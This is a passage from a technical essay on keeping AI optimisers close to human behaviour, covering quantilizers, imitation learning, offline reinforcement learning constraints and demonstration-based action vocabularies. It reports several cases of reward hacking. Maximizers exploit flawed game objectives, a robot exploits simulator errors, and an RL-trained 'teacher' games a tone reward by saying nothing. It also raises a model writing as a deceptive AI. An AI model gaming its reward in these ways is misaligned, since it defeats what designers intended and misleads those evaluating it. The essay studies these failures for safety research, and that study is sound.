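where E_Q[U] is its expected utility, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Setting c to zero gives Taylor's case. With k = 1, moving from imitation to q = 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss from 1 to 10, so the guarantee improves only if expected utility rises by more than 9. Where U barely distinguishes between actions, imitation is the better choice.

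If I has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes instead from either taking the action with the highest U or imitating exactly, and quantilizers in between do worse. If I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. If the first brings an enormous loss and the second an enormous gain, the two can cancel out in the demonstrators' average but leave the strategy with a large net loss. Useful actions often have large benefits that a designer didn't think to write down, so the case that favours quantilizers is fairly special.

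Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, training them to imitate only the human recordings that scored highest on a flawed objective:

| Game | What the designer wants | Flawed objective | What a maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Stay as far right as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Move a simulated one-legged robot forward and keep it up | Lean forward | Leaned and fell over |
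| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | Score well | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. The theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the implicit part can only lower the score, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper.

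Several things could explain the mismatch. The programs learned from a limited number of recordings (380 for Video Pinball), and a trained network only approximates the distribution it imitates. A worst-case guarantee also doesn't predict what happens in a particular game. People who leaned forward more tended to hop better, so selecting the recordings with the most lean also selected better hoppers. The experiments give good evidence that staying near human play prevents the worst exploits, but much weaker evidence that picking the best of human play improves on copying all of it.

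### Where the base distribution comes from

MIRI's example of a base distribution weights actions by how likely a person is to perform them. This is hard to define because a very good model of a nurse might give a 99 percent probability to her asking before giving the pill and spread the last 1 percent over other actions. If U ranks those actions above asking, a 0.01-quantilizer picks only from that last 1 percent, which may reflect the model's uncertainty more than anything the nurse might do.

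One response is that people could have made many other reasonable plans if different ideas had come to mind. A designer could recover this variety by having the model predict what a person would do if she saw the options in a different order, were in a slightly warmer room, or had just thought of a random word. Such variations can also make decisions worse. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket could choose wrongly if the imagined temperature differs from the real one.

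Today the obvious source of human-like actions is a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes asking such a model to continue a text in which a good person explains how they intend to accomplish a task. A single sample is about as safe and useful as a plan from a randomly chosen good person. Asking for an extremely capable person, or taking the best of many samples, produces better plans, but from less familiar parts of the distribution. The model might write as a biologist having the best insight of their life, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer can become more powerful than the underlying model only by becoming more dangerous. A commenter objected that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour.

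Asking for an unusual author weakens the quantilizer guarantee even before any selection. In a short note, Carey points out that a text generator can be modelled as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a million, the prompt can make a continuation up to a million times as likely as it was in human writing overall, so the guarantee is very weak.

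A quantilizer is easy to approximate when q is not too small. In a procedure called best-of-n, the designer draws n samples from the model and takes the one with the highest U. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the samples, and the chance of that is at most n · D(a), so best-of-n satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A large n can still do harm. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the chosen sample scores at least as high as a fresh one on the learned reward with probability n/(n + 1), while the loss in true reward can grow roughly with √n times the reward model's error.

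The computation needed for sampling grows quickly, since choosing the best one in a million actions takes about a million samples. Once sampling becomes impractical, a system would have to search for good actions directly, and training it to do so while respecting the caps is harder. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

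### Rare actions and move 37

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Nobody has to inspect the apples, but a smaller q means picking from a smaller part of the heap. As q shrinks, performance seems to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Good actions can be rare too. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of expert games. Fan Hui, a professional it had beaten 5–0, says in a Google Arts & Culture feature that it calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player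 would choose the move.

With that estimate as the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer would play move 37 at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1 percent of the time, even if U ranked it first. It could play the move every time only if q were 0.0001 or less, and that setting would also make an equally rare disaster certain if U ranked it first. Limiting rare moves has no benefit in Go, because the designers want only to win and U can express that goal completely. In medicine or finance, a rare action might be brilliant or might exploit an omission in U, and its base probability doesn't show which.

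The limit also applies to people's best actions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee Sedol's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game. A 0.01-quantilizer based on human play would rarely match him at his best.

### Learned imitators

The proofs above compare the quantilizer with D, but a designer who trains an imitator has only an approximation of how people act. If people never take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1 percent, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it 10 percent of the time. Ordinary training doesn't reliably remove such errors. It heavily penalises an imitator for giving too little probability to something people did, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do.

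Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this problem in new situations. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how a person acts and updates on everything it sees. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose one hypothesis describes a nurse correctly, and a second makes the same predictions until the first power cut on the ward, then predicts that the nurse will do whatever gets nearly the highest possible U. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. No amount of data from before the power cut changes that ratio, because both hypotheses predict that data equally well. When the power fails, the imitator has to take seriously the possibility that the nurse will now do anything to maximise U.

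The extra length depends on how long it takes to describe U, the new event, and how close to the maximum the behaviour should get. An objective such as "add up the rewards" has a very short description. More training data helps only because the simplest events that have never happened become more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

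The result is stated for a penalty on KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over the new policy's actions. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so this average can't exceed ln(1/q), or about 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. A KL penalty doesn't cap individual actions this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) · exp(R(a)/τ), where D(a) is the base probability, R is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, an action with a base probability of 0.1 percent and a reward 10 higher than everything else gets a probability of about 96 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer would take it at most 1 percent of the time.

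The switch after the power cut incurs a penalty of about 14 nats, applied once over the system's remaining life. A quantilizer that chose once among lifelong policies at q = 0.1 would therefore be well protected if the imitator assigned the maximising policy a probability of only one in a million. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million would not be well protected, nor would one that made six or more separate decisions at q = 0.1.

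The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. Mixtral, the base model, played a student, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher. A second model judged the tone of the student's replies, and the teacher earned more reward when the tone was more positive. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long run of them added up. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies.

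Most of the divergence from Mixtral's predictions came in the first few replies. Continued silence then added little, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to a pattern continuing. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent of comparisons and the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent. A 10-nat budget allows behaviour with a base probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so they infer that the imitator overestimates how often people act this way. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviour, but it did not test whether maximising a reward is itself simple enough for an imitator to give it much probability.

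One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these hypotheses describes the person correctly, no action gets more probability than the person gives it, so actions she would never take get zero. A quantilizer could use these probabilities as its caps and recover the original bound. They usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic problem.

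*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes U pessimistic instead, by training a reward model to give cautious scores. A language model optimised on those scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, because the penalty ruled out good policies. This works only to the extent that the reward model is cautious about the right things, whereas Taylor's bound holds however wrong U is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitators themselves, rejecting six arguments that a very advanced imitator would threaten human survival. Their view fits the earlier theorem, in which the danger comes from an optimiser that searches for the imitator's improbable outputs.

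### Values that the utility function leaves out

A quantilizer does not infer what people value. Somebody has to supply U, perhaps using the methods in the previous sections, and the quantilizer limits the damage if U is wrong. It can still preserve values that U leaves out. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* uses a definition in which actions tied at the cut-off keep their base proportions. Suppose that, on the ward where nurses skip the question once in a hundred decisions, U counts only pain relief and scores both ways of giving the pill equally. The quantilizer then asks first 89 times out of 90, as the nurses do when they give a pill, even though U does not include consent.

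This protection weakens when U scores giving the pill without asking above asking first. If U also rewards speed, for example, giving the pill without asking ranks first. A 0.1-quantilizer then skips the question 10 percent of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer never asks.

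## Staying within the actions found in the data

A quantilizer limits how much more often a system takes an action than people did. A support constraint is looser, because it only requires that the action appear in the data. Researchers adopted it because programs that learned from recordings kept failing without some such limit, so any protection it gives to human values is a side effect.

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out during training. Each recorded step contains a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. This method suits fields like medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. The goal is to do better than the people in the recordings, not just imitate them, for example by combining the best parts of several attempts.

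### Why untried actions look valuable

Most of these programs learn a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the total reward they expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and the maximum runs over every action a′ in the action vocabulary.

The trouble comes from taking the maximum over actions. Suppose the household robot reaches the kitchen door. The recordings show one action there, worth 6, and the vocabulary contains ten others that nobody tried, each worth 5. The network that estimates Q still produces a number for each of these ten. If its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.1 on average. The robot picks that action and gets 5, when the recorded action would have given it 6.

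The error then spreads backwards, because the step that leads to the door now has 8.1 in its target instead of 6. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error at one step is at most the new error added at that step plus γ times the largest error at the next step. If every step adds an error of 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can reach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

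A robot that learns by trial and error would take the overrated action, get less reward than it had estimated and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so it never gets that correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed this by training two copies of one algorithm on the same growing set of data. One copy chose the actions that produced the data. The other only learned from the data, and it did much worse in every trial.

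In the same experiments, a program that learned from recordings of an expert soon drifted towards actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control. Kumar and colleagues found that adding more expert data didn't solve the problem. Ordinary methods often did better with data from random behaviour, which includes every action, even those that turn out badly.

### Three early remedies

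Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns which actions the data contain in each situation and generates n candidates. A second network may adjust each candidate slightly, and the program takes the one with the highest Q. BCQ is imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments of any size. Without adjustments, it is the best-of-n procedure from the previous section, so at each decision it is at most n times as likely as the generative model to take any given action.

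In one test, the demonstrator was an expert who acted at random 30 percent of the time and added noise to the other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator, while plain imitation did poorly. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had produced all the data, existing offline methods failed to beat that policy.

Kumar and colleagues criticized constraints that keep a policy too close to the demonstrators' action frequencies. If the demonstrators act almost at random, a policy that matches them will too, even when the data show which actions work. Their method, BEAR, tries to match only the support, which is the set of actions the demonstrators take. In their analysis, a policy may use an action with any probability, provided that the demonstrators take it at least a fraction ε of the time. Lowering ε makes the constraint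 less likely to exclude the best policy, but it also admits actions with little data, whose estimated values are less reliable.

Nobody knows the demonstrators' exact action probabilities, so BEAR compares a few actions sampled from the data with a few sampled from the policy. With only four or five samples, the comparison depends more on which actions occur than on how often they occur. When trained on a million steps of data from a half-trained robot controller, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ, which often did no better than imitation. Replacing the comparison with a KL penalty worsened the results on these data.

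*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves every action on the list and lowers the values of doubtful ones. In the version that Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning*, set out, training minimises half the usual squared error plus

α · (average Q of actions the policy would choose − average Q of actions in the data).

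For a single decision in which each action has its own separate value, the minimum is at

Q(a) = r(a) − α · (π(a)/β(a) − 1),

where π(a) is how often the policy takes action a and β(a) is how often the demonstrators did. An action that the policy takes ten times as often as they did loses 9α. An action that never appears in the data keeps losing value for as long as the policy takes it. The penalty therefore depends on the same ratio that a quantilizer caps.

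All three methods treat the recorded rewards as correct. They protect against mistakes about actions nobody tried, but not against a reward function that overrates an action people did take.

### Support constraints in 2025 and 2026

Inflated values are still a central concern. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies value overestimation outside the data's support as the field's main challenge. *LASER* (2026) repeats the criticism that penalties for distance from the demonstrators' policy may fail to exclude unseen actions or may prevent improvement, depending on the distance used.

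Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy close to the demonstrators' in this sense can outperform them only by a limited amount, so poor demonstrators limit its performance even if the best action is in the data. Mao and colleagues consider support constraints the least restrictive kind, but enforcing one usually requires an accurate model of the demonstrators. If that model can generate an action no demonstrator took, the action counts as supported.

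Their alternative needs no such model. It allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and that distance is larger around actions the program rates as poor, because they leave more room for improvement. This seems risky if the reward function is wrong. If the program rated the nurses' best conduct as poor, it would search most widely around that conduct and stay closest to the conduct it had overrated.

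Another approach builds the constraint into the system. *ReFORM* (2026) trains a model that turns random noise into actions like those in the data, then trains a second model to choose the noise. The second model can change which actions are likely, but it can't lead to actions that the first model can't produce, so there is no penalty weight to set.

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, used the same idea on a robot hand. They trained a base policy on real demonstrations, froze it, and trained a steering policy in simulation to choose the base policy's noise. Across eight tasks, such as pouring a ball and picking up a credit card, average success on the real robot rose from 37.8 to 89.9 percent. The best alternative reached 59.5 percent. Their best version also made small corrections to the base policy's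 actions, which loosens the constraint slightly, but a strict version also beat the alternatives.

Without a constraint, the robot learned to exploit errors in the simulator. In a ball-pushing task, it struck the table hard and trapped the ball, which worked only in simulation. A penalty for departing from the demonstrations was difficult to tune. On one task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous movement, while a strong one preserved the base policy's failures. With the best setting, the robot succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the base policy and 100 percent for the steered policy.

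How well steering worked depended on which actions the demonstrations contained. A base policy trained on bottles sometimes pinched the bottle's neck, and steering raised its success at picking up a carrot from 22 to 67 percent. Steering failed with a base policy trained on cups because that policy never pinched. In another test, Yu and colleagues added 40 demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed, dropped or disturbed a cube and then recovered. The base policy got no better, but the steered policy succeeded every time, compared with 40 percent of the time when the extra demonstrations showed only good grasps. The recorded mistakes were useful because the reward correctly identified success. They also made dropping the cube an action that steering could select, so a reward function that mistook a drop for a success could have made drops routine.

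### One rare action under four rules

Suppose the nurses on a ward take a certain action 5 percent of the time, and the learner scores it 1 point higher than their other actions. The action might be an excellent way of easing pain that only one experienced nurse uses, or it might be giving a pill without asking the patient, which the learner overrates because its reward function counts speed but not consent. The frequency and score are the same in both cases, so each rule makes the learner take the action equally often.

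Under a KL penalty of weight 1, the learner takes the action with probability 0.05e/(0.05e + 0.95), or about 12.5 percent. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it half the time, as with the walk across the rug. A pure support constraint lets the learner take it every time. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an action the nurses take once in a thousand decisions.

| Rule | Nurses do it 5% of the time | Nurses do it 0.1% of the time |
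|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5% | 0.1% |
| KL penalty of weight 1 | 12.5% | 0.27% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 50% | 1% |
| Support constraint | 100% | 100% |

If the 5 percent action really is better by 1, the learner gains 0.075 per decision over the nurses with the KL penalty, 0.45 with the quantilizer, 0.95 with the support constraint and nothing with imitation. If the action is really worse by 10, the learner does worse than the nurses by 0.75, 4.5 and 9.5 per decision with the first three methods, and still matches them with imitation.

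The size of an action's lead in score matters under the KL penalty but not under the support constraint. A large enough lead outweighs the penalty, as in the previous section. With a lead of 0.01, the penalised learner hardly departs from imitation, but the support constraint still lets the learner take the action every time. The size of the lead also matters in conservative Q-learning. With α = 1 and a lead of 1, the formula above gives the action the same value as the alternatives when the learner takes it 9.75 percent of the time.

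A designer can soften a support constraint by making the learner choose at random, with better actions more likely. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a version in which each supported action has a probability proportional to exp(A/α), where A is its advantage over the policy's average and α sets the amount of randomness. How often the demonstrators chose each action does not affect these probabilities. With α = 1, the learner chooses the nurses' rare action 73 percent of the time if the list has one alternative, but 21 percent of the time if it has ten alternatives as good as that one. Duplicating an entry therefore changes how the learner behaves, as it did with the red and blue buses.

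A support constraint also applies to each action separately, so it does not limit how often a system uses a rare action or which actions it combines. If the learner scored the maximum dose highest, the constraint would allow the dangerous run of five from the previous section, even if no nurse had ever given that dose twice in a day.

A threshold like BEAR's ε helps a little. Setting it at 1 percent would remove the action that nurses take once in a thousand decisions, whether that action was a mistake or the best choice, and would leave the action they take 5 percent of the time unrestricted.

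### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Even so, staying within the data can make up for a very bad reward function. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used the true rewards and three wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

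The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm designed to underestimate whatever the data leave uncertain. In the tasks, simulated robots have to move forward quickly. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Robot and data | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, half-trained controller | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
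| Two-legged walker, half-trained controller | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different controllers | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah-like runner, half-trained and expert controllers | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, an agent rewarded for falling over and moving backwards hopped forward better than one given the true reward. Some robot-arm tasks gave similar results. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92 percent of the time with the reversed reward and 82 percent with the true one, while imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time.

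Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and the way people collect data. Recordings of the hopper stop when it falls, so the longest ones tend to show the best hopping. A pessimistic learner treats everything beyond the data as very bad, and it can stay within the data indefinitely only by staying upright. If the reversed reward is −1 per step and γ is 0.99, hopping forever is worth −100. In ATAC's settings, estimated values can fall as low as −200, so the learner can rate leaving the data as worse than hopping forever.

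They call this tendency the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, among policies that stay within the data in the long run. If all of those policies are good, the reward hardly matters. Either a correct reward or favourable data can therefore be enough for the learner to behave well.

This is the best experimental support for the safety claim so far. Li and colleagues also tested safety directly by taking 16 sets of recordings from a safety benchmark, deleting every step that broke a safety rule, and running ATAC without giving it the rules. ATAC met the benchmark's standard for safety in nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task, which was given the rules, met it in seven. But in the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC exceeded the limit on violations by a factor of 2.8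 to 6, so deleting bad examples was not always enough to make it safe.

### Good behaviour as evidence of good values

The same results make it harder to tell whether a system has learned the right values. The better a vocabulary prevents agents with wrong values from behaving badly, the less an observer can infer from good behaviour. Suppose agents with the right reward behave well 95 percent of the time, and agents with a wrong one do so 90 percent of the time because the data limit what they do. Seeing an agent behave well then multiplies the odds that its reward is right by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If agents with a wrong reward behaved well only 10 percent of the time, the same observation would multiply the odds by 9.5.

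Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran into this problem when they looked for tasks on which to test learned rewards. They took 17 standard tasks and replaced every reward with zero or with the average reward over the dataset. They measured how much performance fell, as a share of the gap between the true reward's result and the worst alternative, which could be random behaviour. The loss was under 20 percent in 12 of the 17 tasks, and six of those showed no loss. With data from a half-trained hopper, for example, training on the average reward scored 1,193, while training on the true reward scored 1,152.

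Their explanation is imitation rather than the survival instinct. When every reward is zero, the algorithm in these tests just imitates the demonstrators, which is enough if the demonstrators are good. Under either explanation, a researcher who learned a reward function from people's preferences and tested it on the hopper could report excellent results even if that function contained no information about those preferences.

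The reward mattered a great deal in the mazes, where the recordings show a ball travelling between random points. In the medium-sized maze, an agent trained with the true reward scored 135, one trained with the average reward scored 31, and random behaviour scored 45. Shin and colleagues also used similar recordings from an open space to teach one agent to circle counter-clockwise and another to circle clockwise. No recording contained a full circle, so the agents had to join pieces of different journeys. Both stayed within the recorded movements, and only the learned reward determined which way they went.

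Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. An evaluator can use the same method to check a learned reward. If the system behaves the same way when trained with zeros in place of that reward, its behaviour is no evidence that the reward is right.

### When the protection fails

Diverse data weaken the protection because they offer more ways to stay within the recordings, some of them bad, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. The runner's recordings also all last 1,000 steps because it never has to stop early, so a recording's length doesn't indicate how well the runner did. Yu and colleagues found that broader demonstrations let a robot improve more, and Shin and colleagues needed varied data to teach new behaviour, but the same variety makes a system more dependent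 on having the right reward.

The algorithm also has to be pessimistic enough. On the walker data in the second row, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zero rewards.

Whether the data include failures also matters. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the hopper or walker fell. If the data had included falling as a final state, an agent could have stayed within the data by lying on the floor. Even the correct reward may also not help if the data favour the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that agents can learn racial or gender biases this way, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily remove them.

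Restricting a learner to actions found in the data gives no protection against a terrible action that an otherwise excellent demonstrator occasionally takes. An imitator would repeat the mistake about as rarely as she made it, but an offline learner whose reward function favours the mistake can make it every time without leaving the data.

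## Action vocabularies built from demonstrations

Quantilizers and support constraints start with a fixed list of actions and limit how a learner uses it. Several groups of roboticists build the list itself from recordings of people, so that a robot can choose only actions similar to the ones those people performed. They do this mainly to speed up learning. A simulated hand with 24 separate controls has more than 16 million possible actions even if each control has only two settings, and a robot learning by trial and error would waste most of its time on useless ones. Any safety benefit is a by-product, and its size depends on how the designer builds the list.

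### A few candidates for each situation

When people steer around an obstacle, half of them may go left (−1) and half right (+1). An imitator that outputs one action and minimises its squared error will output the average, 0, and drive into the obstacle. AQuaDem, the method in *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, avoids this with a network that proposes K candidate actions, Ψ₁(s) to Ψ_K(s), for each situation s. For each recorded action a, training lowers the loss

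−log Σ exp(−‖Ψₖ(s) − a‖² / T), where the sum runs over the K candidates.

The loss is low if any candidate is close to a, so with K = 2 one candidate can settle on the left and the other on the right. With K = 1, the method reduces to ordinary imitation.

The temperature T determines how much the other candidates matter. With T = 10 in this example, all the candidates settle at 0, so the robot can only hit the obstacle. With T = 0.01 and three candidates, two settle at −1 and +1, and the third may stay wherever it started. If it started at 0, it adds only about e⁻¹⁰⁰ to the sum, too little for training to move it. The robot can then choose to drive into the obstacle, though nobody demonstrated it.

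This happened in a small grid world, where candidate actions that the demonstrator never took appeared at T = 0.001. The value chosen for the main experiments, which used a simulated hand, was also 0.001. But the hand's actions have many more dimensions and a different scale, so the grid-world result doesn't establish that stray candidates appeared there too.

For those experiments, the vocabulary came from 25 episodes a person recorded in virtual reality, and ten candidate actions per situation worked best. The robot then learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise. On three of four tasks (opening a door, hammering and turning a pen), it succeeded far more often than a robot that also learned from the demonstrations but could use any action. Both did poorly on the fourth task, moving a ball to a target.

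The door task also came close to testing the safety claim. The unrestricted robots earned more total reward than the restricted one but did not succeed more often. They slapped the handle and yanked it back, while the restricted robot opened the door much as the person had. The restricted robot was gentle because of its vocabulary, since the reward did not cover rough handling.

The evidence for this is a set of videos, but a separate imitation experiment measured how far the situations a robot visited were from those in the human recordings. On all four tasks, a robot restricted to the candidate actions stayed closer to the recordings than one with the same imitation objective and a free choice of actions.

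The paper acknowledges that the new vocabulary may not be able to express the best policy, depending mainly on the quality of the demonstrations. If slapping the handle does no harm, the restricted robot gave up reward without gaining anything. The paper also suggests, as a topic for future work, that the constraint "arguably reduces a notion of risk".

The candidate actions have to depend on the situation. When the researchers used the same list of 5, 10 or 25 actions in every situation, the robot never succeeded at any task. The best number of candidates depends on how varied the behaviour is. For recordings of a person playing freely with objects on a desk, 30 candidates worked better than 10.

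### Codes for learning offline

Luo and colleagues build a vocabulary for robots that learn only from recordings. They use a vector-quantized autoencoder, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder network takes a situation and the action someone took there, and outputs a vector.
2. The program replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of K vectors. The number of the entry is the action's code.
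3. A decoder network takes the situation and the code, and tries to reconstruct the original action.

Training reduces the reconstruction error and pulls the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other. The robot's policy then chooses a code, and the decoder turns it into a movement.

The advantage is that a program can compute offline constraints exactly. Conservative Q-learning, for example, has a penalty that involves the values of all possible actions, and a program can only estimate this from samples when actions are continuous. With K codes, it can simply add them up. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, the penalty is

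log Σ exp(Q(s, i)) − Q(s, c),

where the sum runs over the codes i, and c is the code of the recorded action. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with values Q would choose c, which is exactly what an imitator minimises. The weight on the penalty therefore sets the balance between imitating people and pursuing the reward.

In a maze with only three recordings, all optimal, the sampled estimate of the penalty drifted far from its true value and performance collapsed, while training with codes stayed stable. On five robot-arm tasks with 200 successful human demonstrations each, codes raised the average success rate of conservative Q-learning from 17 to 43 percent and that of plain imitation from 23 to 42 percent. Imitation has no penalty to compute, so exact constraints can't explain its gain. Much of the benefit may come from separating distinct ways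 of doing a task, as AQuaDem's candidates do. A carefully tuned imitator without codes outperformed both methods with codes, reaching 64 percent.

The penalty is exact for codes, but not for the actions they represent. Luo and colleagues warn that a coarse code can cover both actions from the data and actions nobody took. This does no harm if the decoder always outputs one of the recorded actions. But if steering left and steering right around an obstacle share a code, a decoder that minimises squared error outputs their average and hits the obstacle. The penalty would not discourage this, because the code is among the most common in the data.

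As with AQuaDem, the codes have to depend on the situation. On three simulated walking and hopping tasks, conservative Q-learning averaged 75 with codes that depended on the situation and 7 with codes that did not. Luo and colleagues also note that data collected later may invalidate the codes.

### Merging frequent sequences

The entries so far last for a single time step. *Subwords as Skills* builds longer ones with byte-pair encoding, the procedure from the first section that repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. It first uses k-means to sort the recorded actions into a few groups, by default twice as many as the robot has controls. It then merges pairs until it has many long sequences, and prunes these to 16 skills. It keeps the first ten-action sequences that the merging produced, and if there are fewer than 16, it adds nine-action sequences, then eight-action ones,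 and so on. The pruning removes near-duplicates, which would otherwise split probability between them.

For example, suppose we build an action vocabulary from ten recordings of a person carrying coffee. In six, she does "step, left, step, put down". In three, she does "step, right, step, put down". In one, she does "step, look, step, put down" because she stops to check whether a child is coming through the door.

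| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step + put down | 10 | A |
| 2 | step + left | 6 | B |
| 3 | B + A | 6 | step, left, step, put down |
| 4 | step + right | 3 | C |
| 5 | C + A | 3 | step, right, step, put down |
| 6 | step + look | 1 | D |
| 7 | D + A | 1 | step, look, step, put down |

Ties, such as the one between "step + left" and "left + A" in the second merge, don't affect the final list. If the designer keeps two four-action skills, the robot can deliver coffee to the left or to the right, but it can never stop to look. It can't take a single step either, because pruning removed the short entries. Byte-pair encoding for text normally keeps single characters, so a language model can still spell a rare word.

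A sequence's frequency determines whether it is kept on the list of skills, but not how often the robot can use it afterwards. With room for three skills, the careful delivery would have been kept, and the robot could have used it every time. With room for only two, it is dropped, however much the reward favours looking. The same rule would have removed a recording in which the person dropped the cup, so pruning by frequency removes rare precautions along with rare mistakes.

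Filtering can remove precautions from the data even before the merging starts. In maze recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the demonstrator often crashed into walls, flipped over or got stuck, so the researchers deleted every ten-step stretch in which the robot hardly moved. That makes sense for a robot stuck against a wall, but in recordings from a home, the same filter would delete the moments when someone waits for a child to pass.

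The paper acknowledges that the skills may lack a sequence that a new task requires, either because nobody demonstrated it or because the extraction missed it, and that exploring with these skills may be unsafe. A skill runs open-loop, so the robot carries out all ten actions without reacting to what happens in between.

The method works well for learning quickly. It extracted its skills in about three seconds, compared with 36 hours for one alternative, and the robot solved mazes in which most other methods never reached the goal. In one maze, larger vocabularies made learning harder, which gives designers a reason to keep the vocabulary small. On a hopping task that needs fine control, every version of the method did worse than learning with continuous actions.

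A list of 16 skills is also short enough for a person to inspect. The maze skills were straight runs and turns, and the skills from a simulated kitchen included reaching, pulling and pushing. Someone who watched them all could notice that none was a pause.

### Compression that keeps rare movements

Byte-pair encoding can preserve all the information in its input. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) uses it for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements as tokens. Earlier such models divided each control's range into 256 bins and used one token per control per time step. For a two-armed robot folding shirts, one second of movement took 700 tokens. Neighbouring tokens were nearly identical, so a model could score well in training by copying the previous one.

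FAST converts a second of movement into tokens as follows:

1. It rescales each control so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the data become −1 and 1, which limits the effect of outliers.
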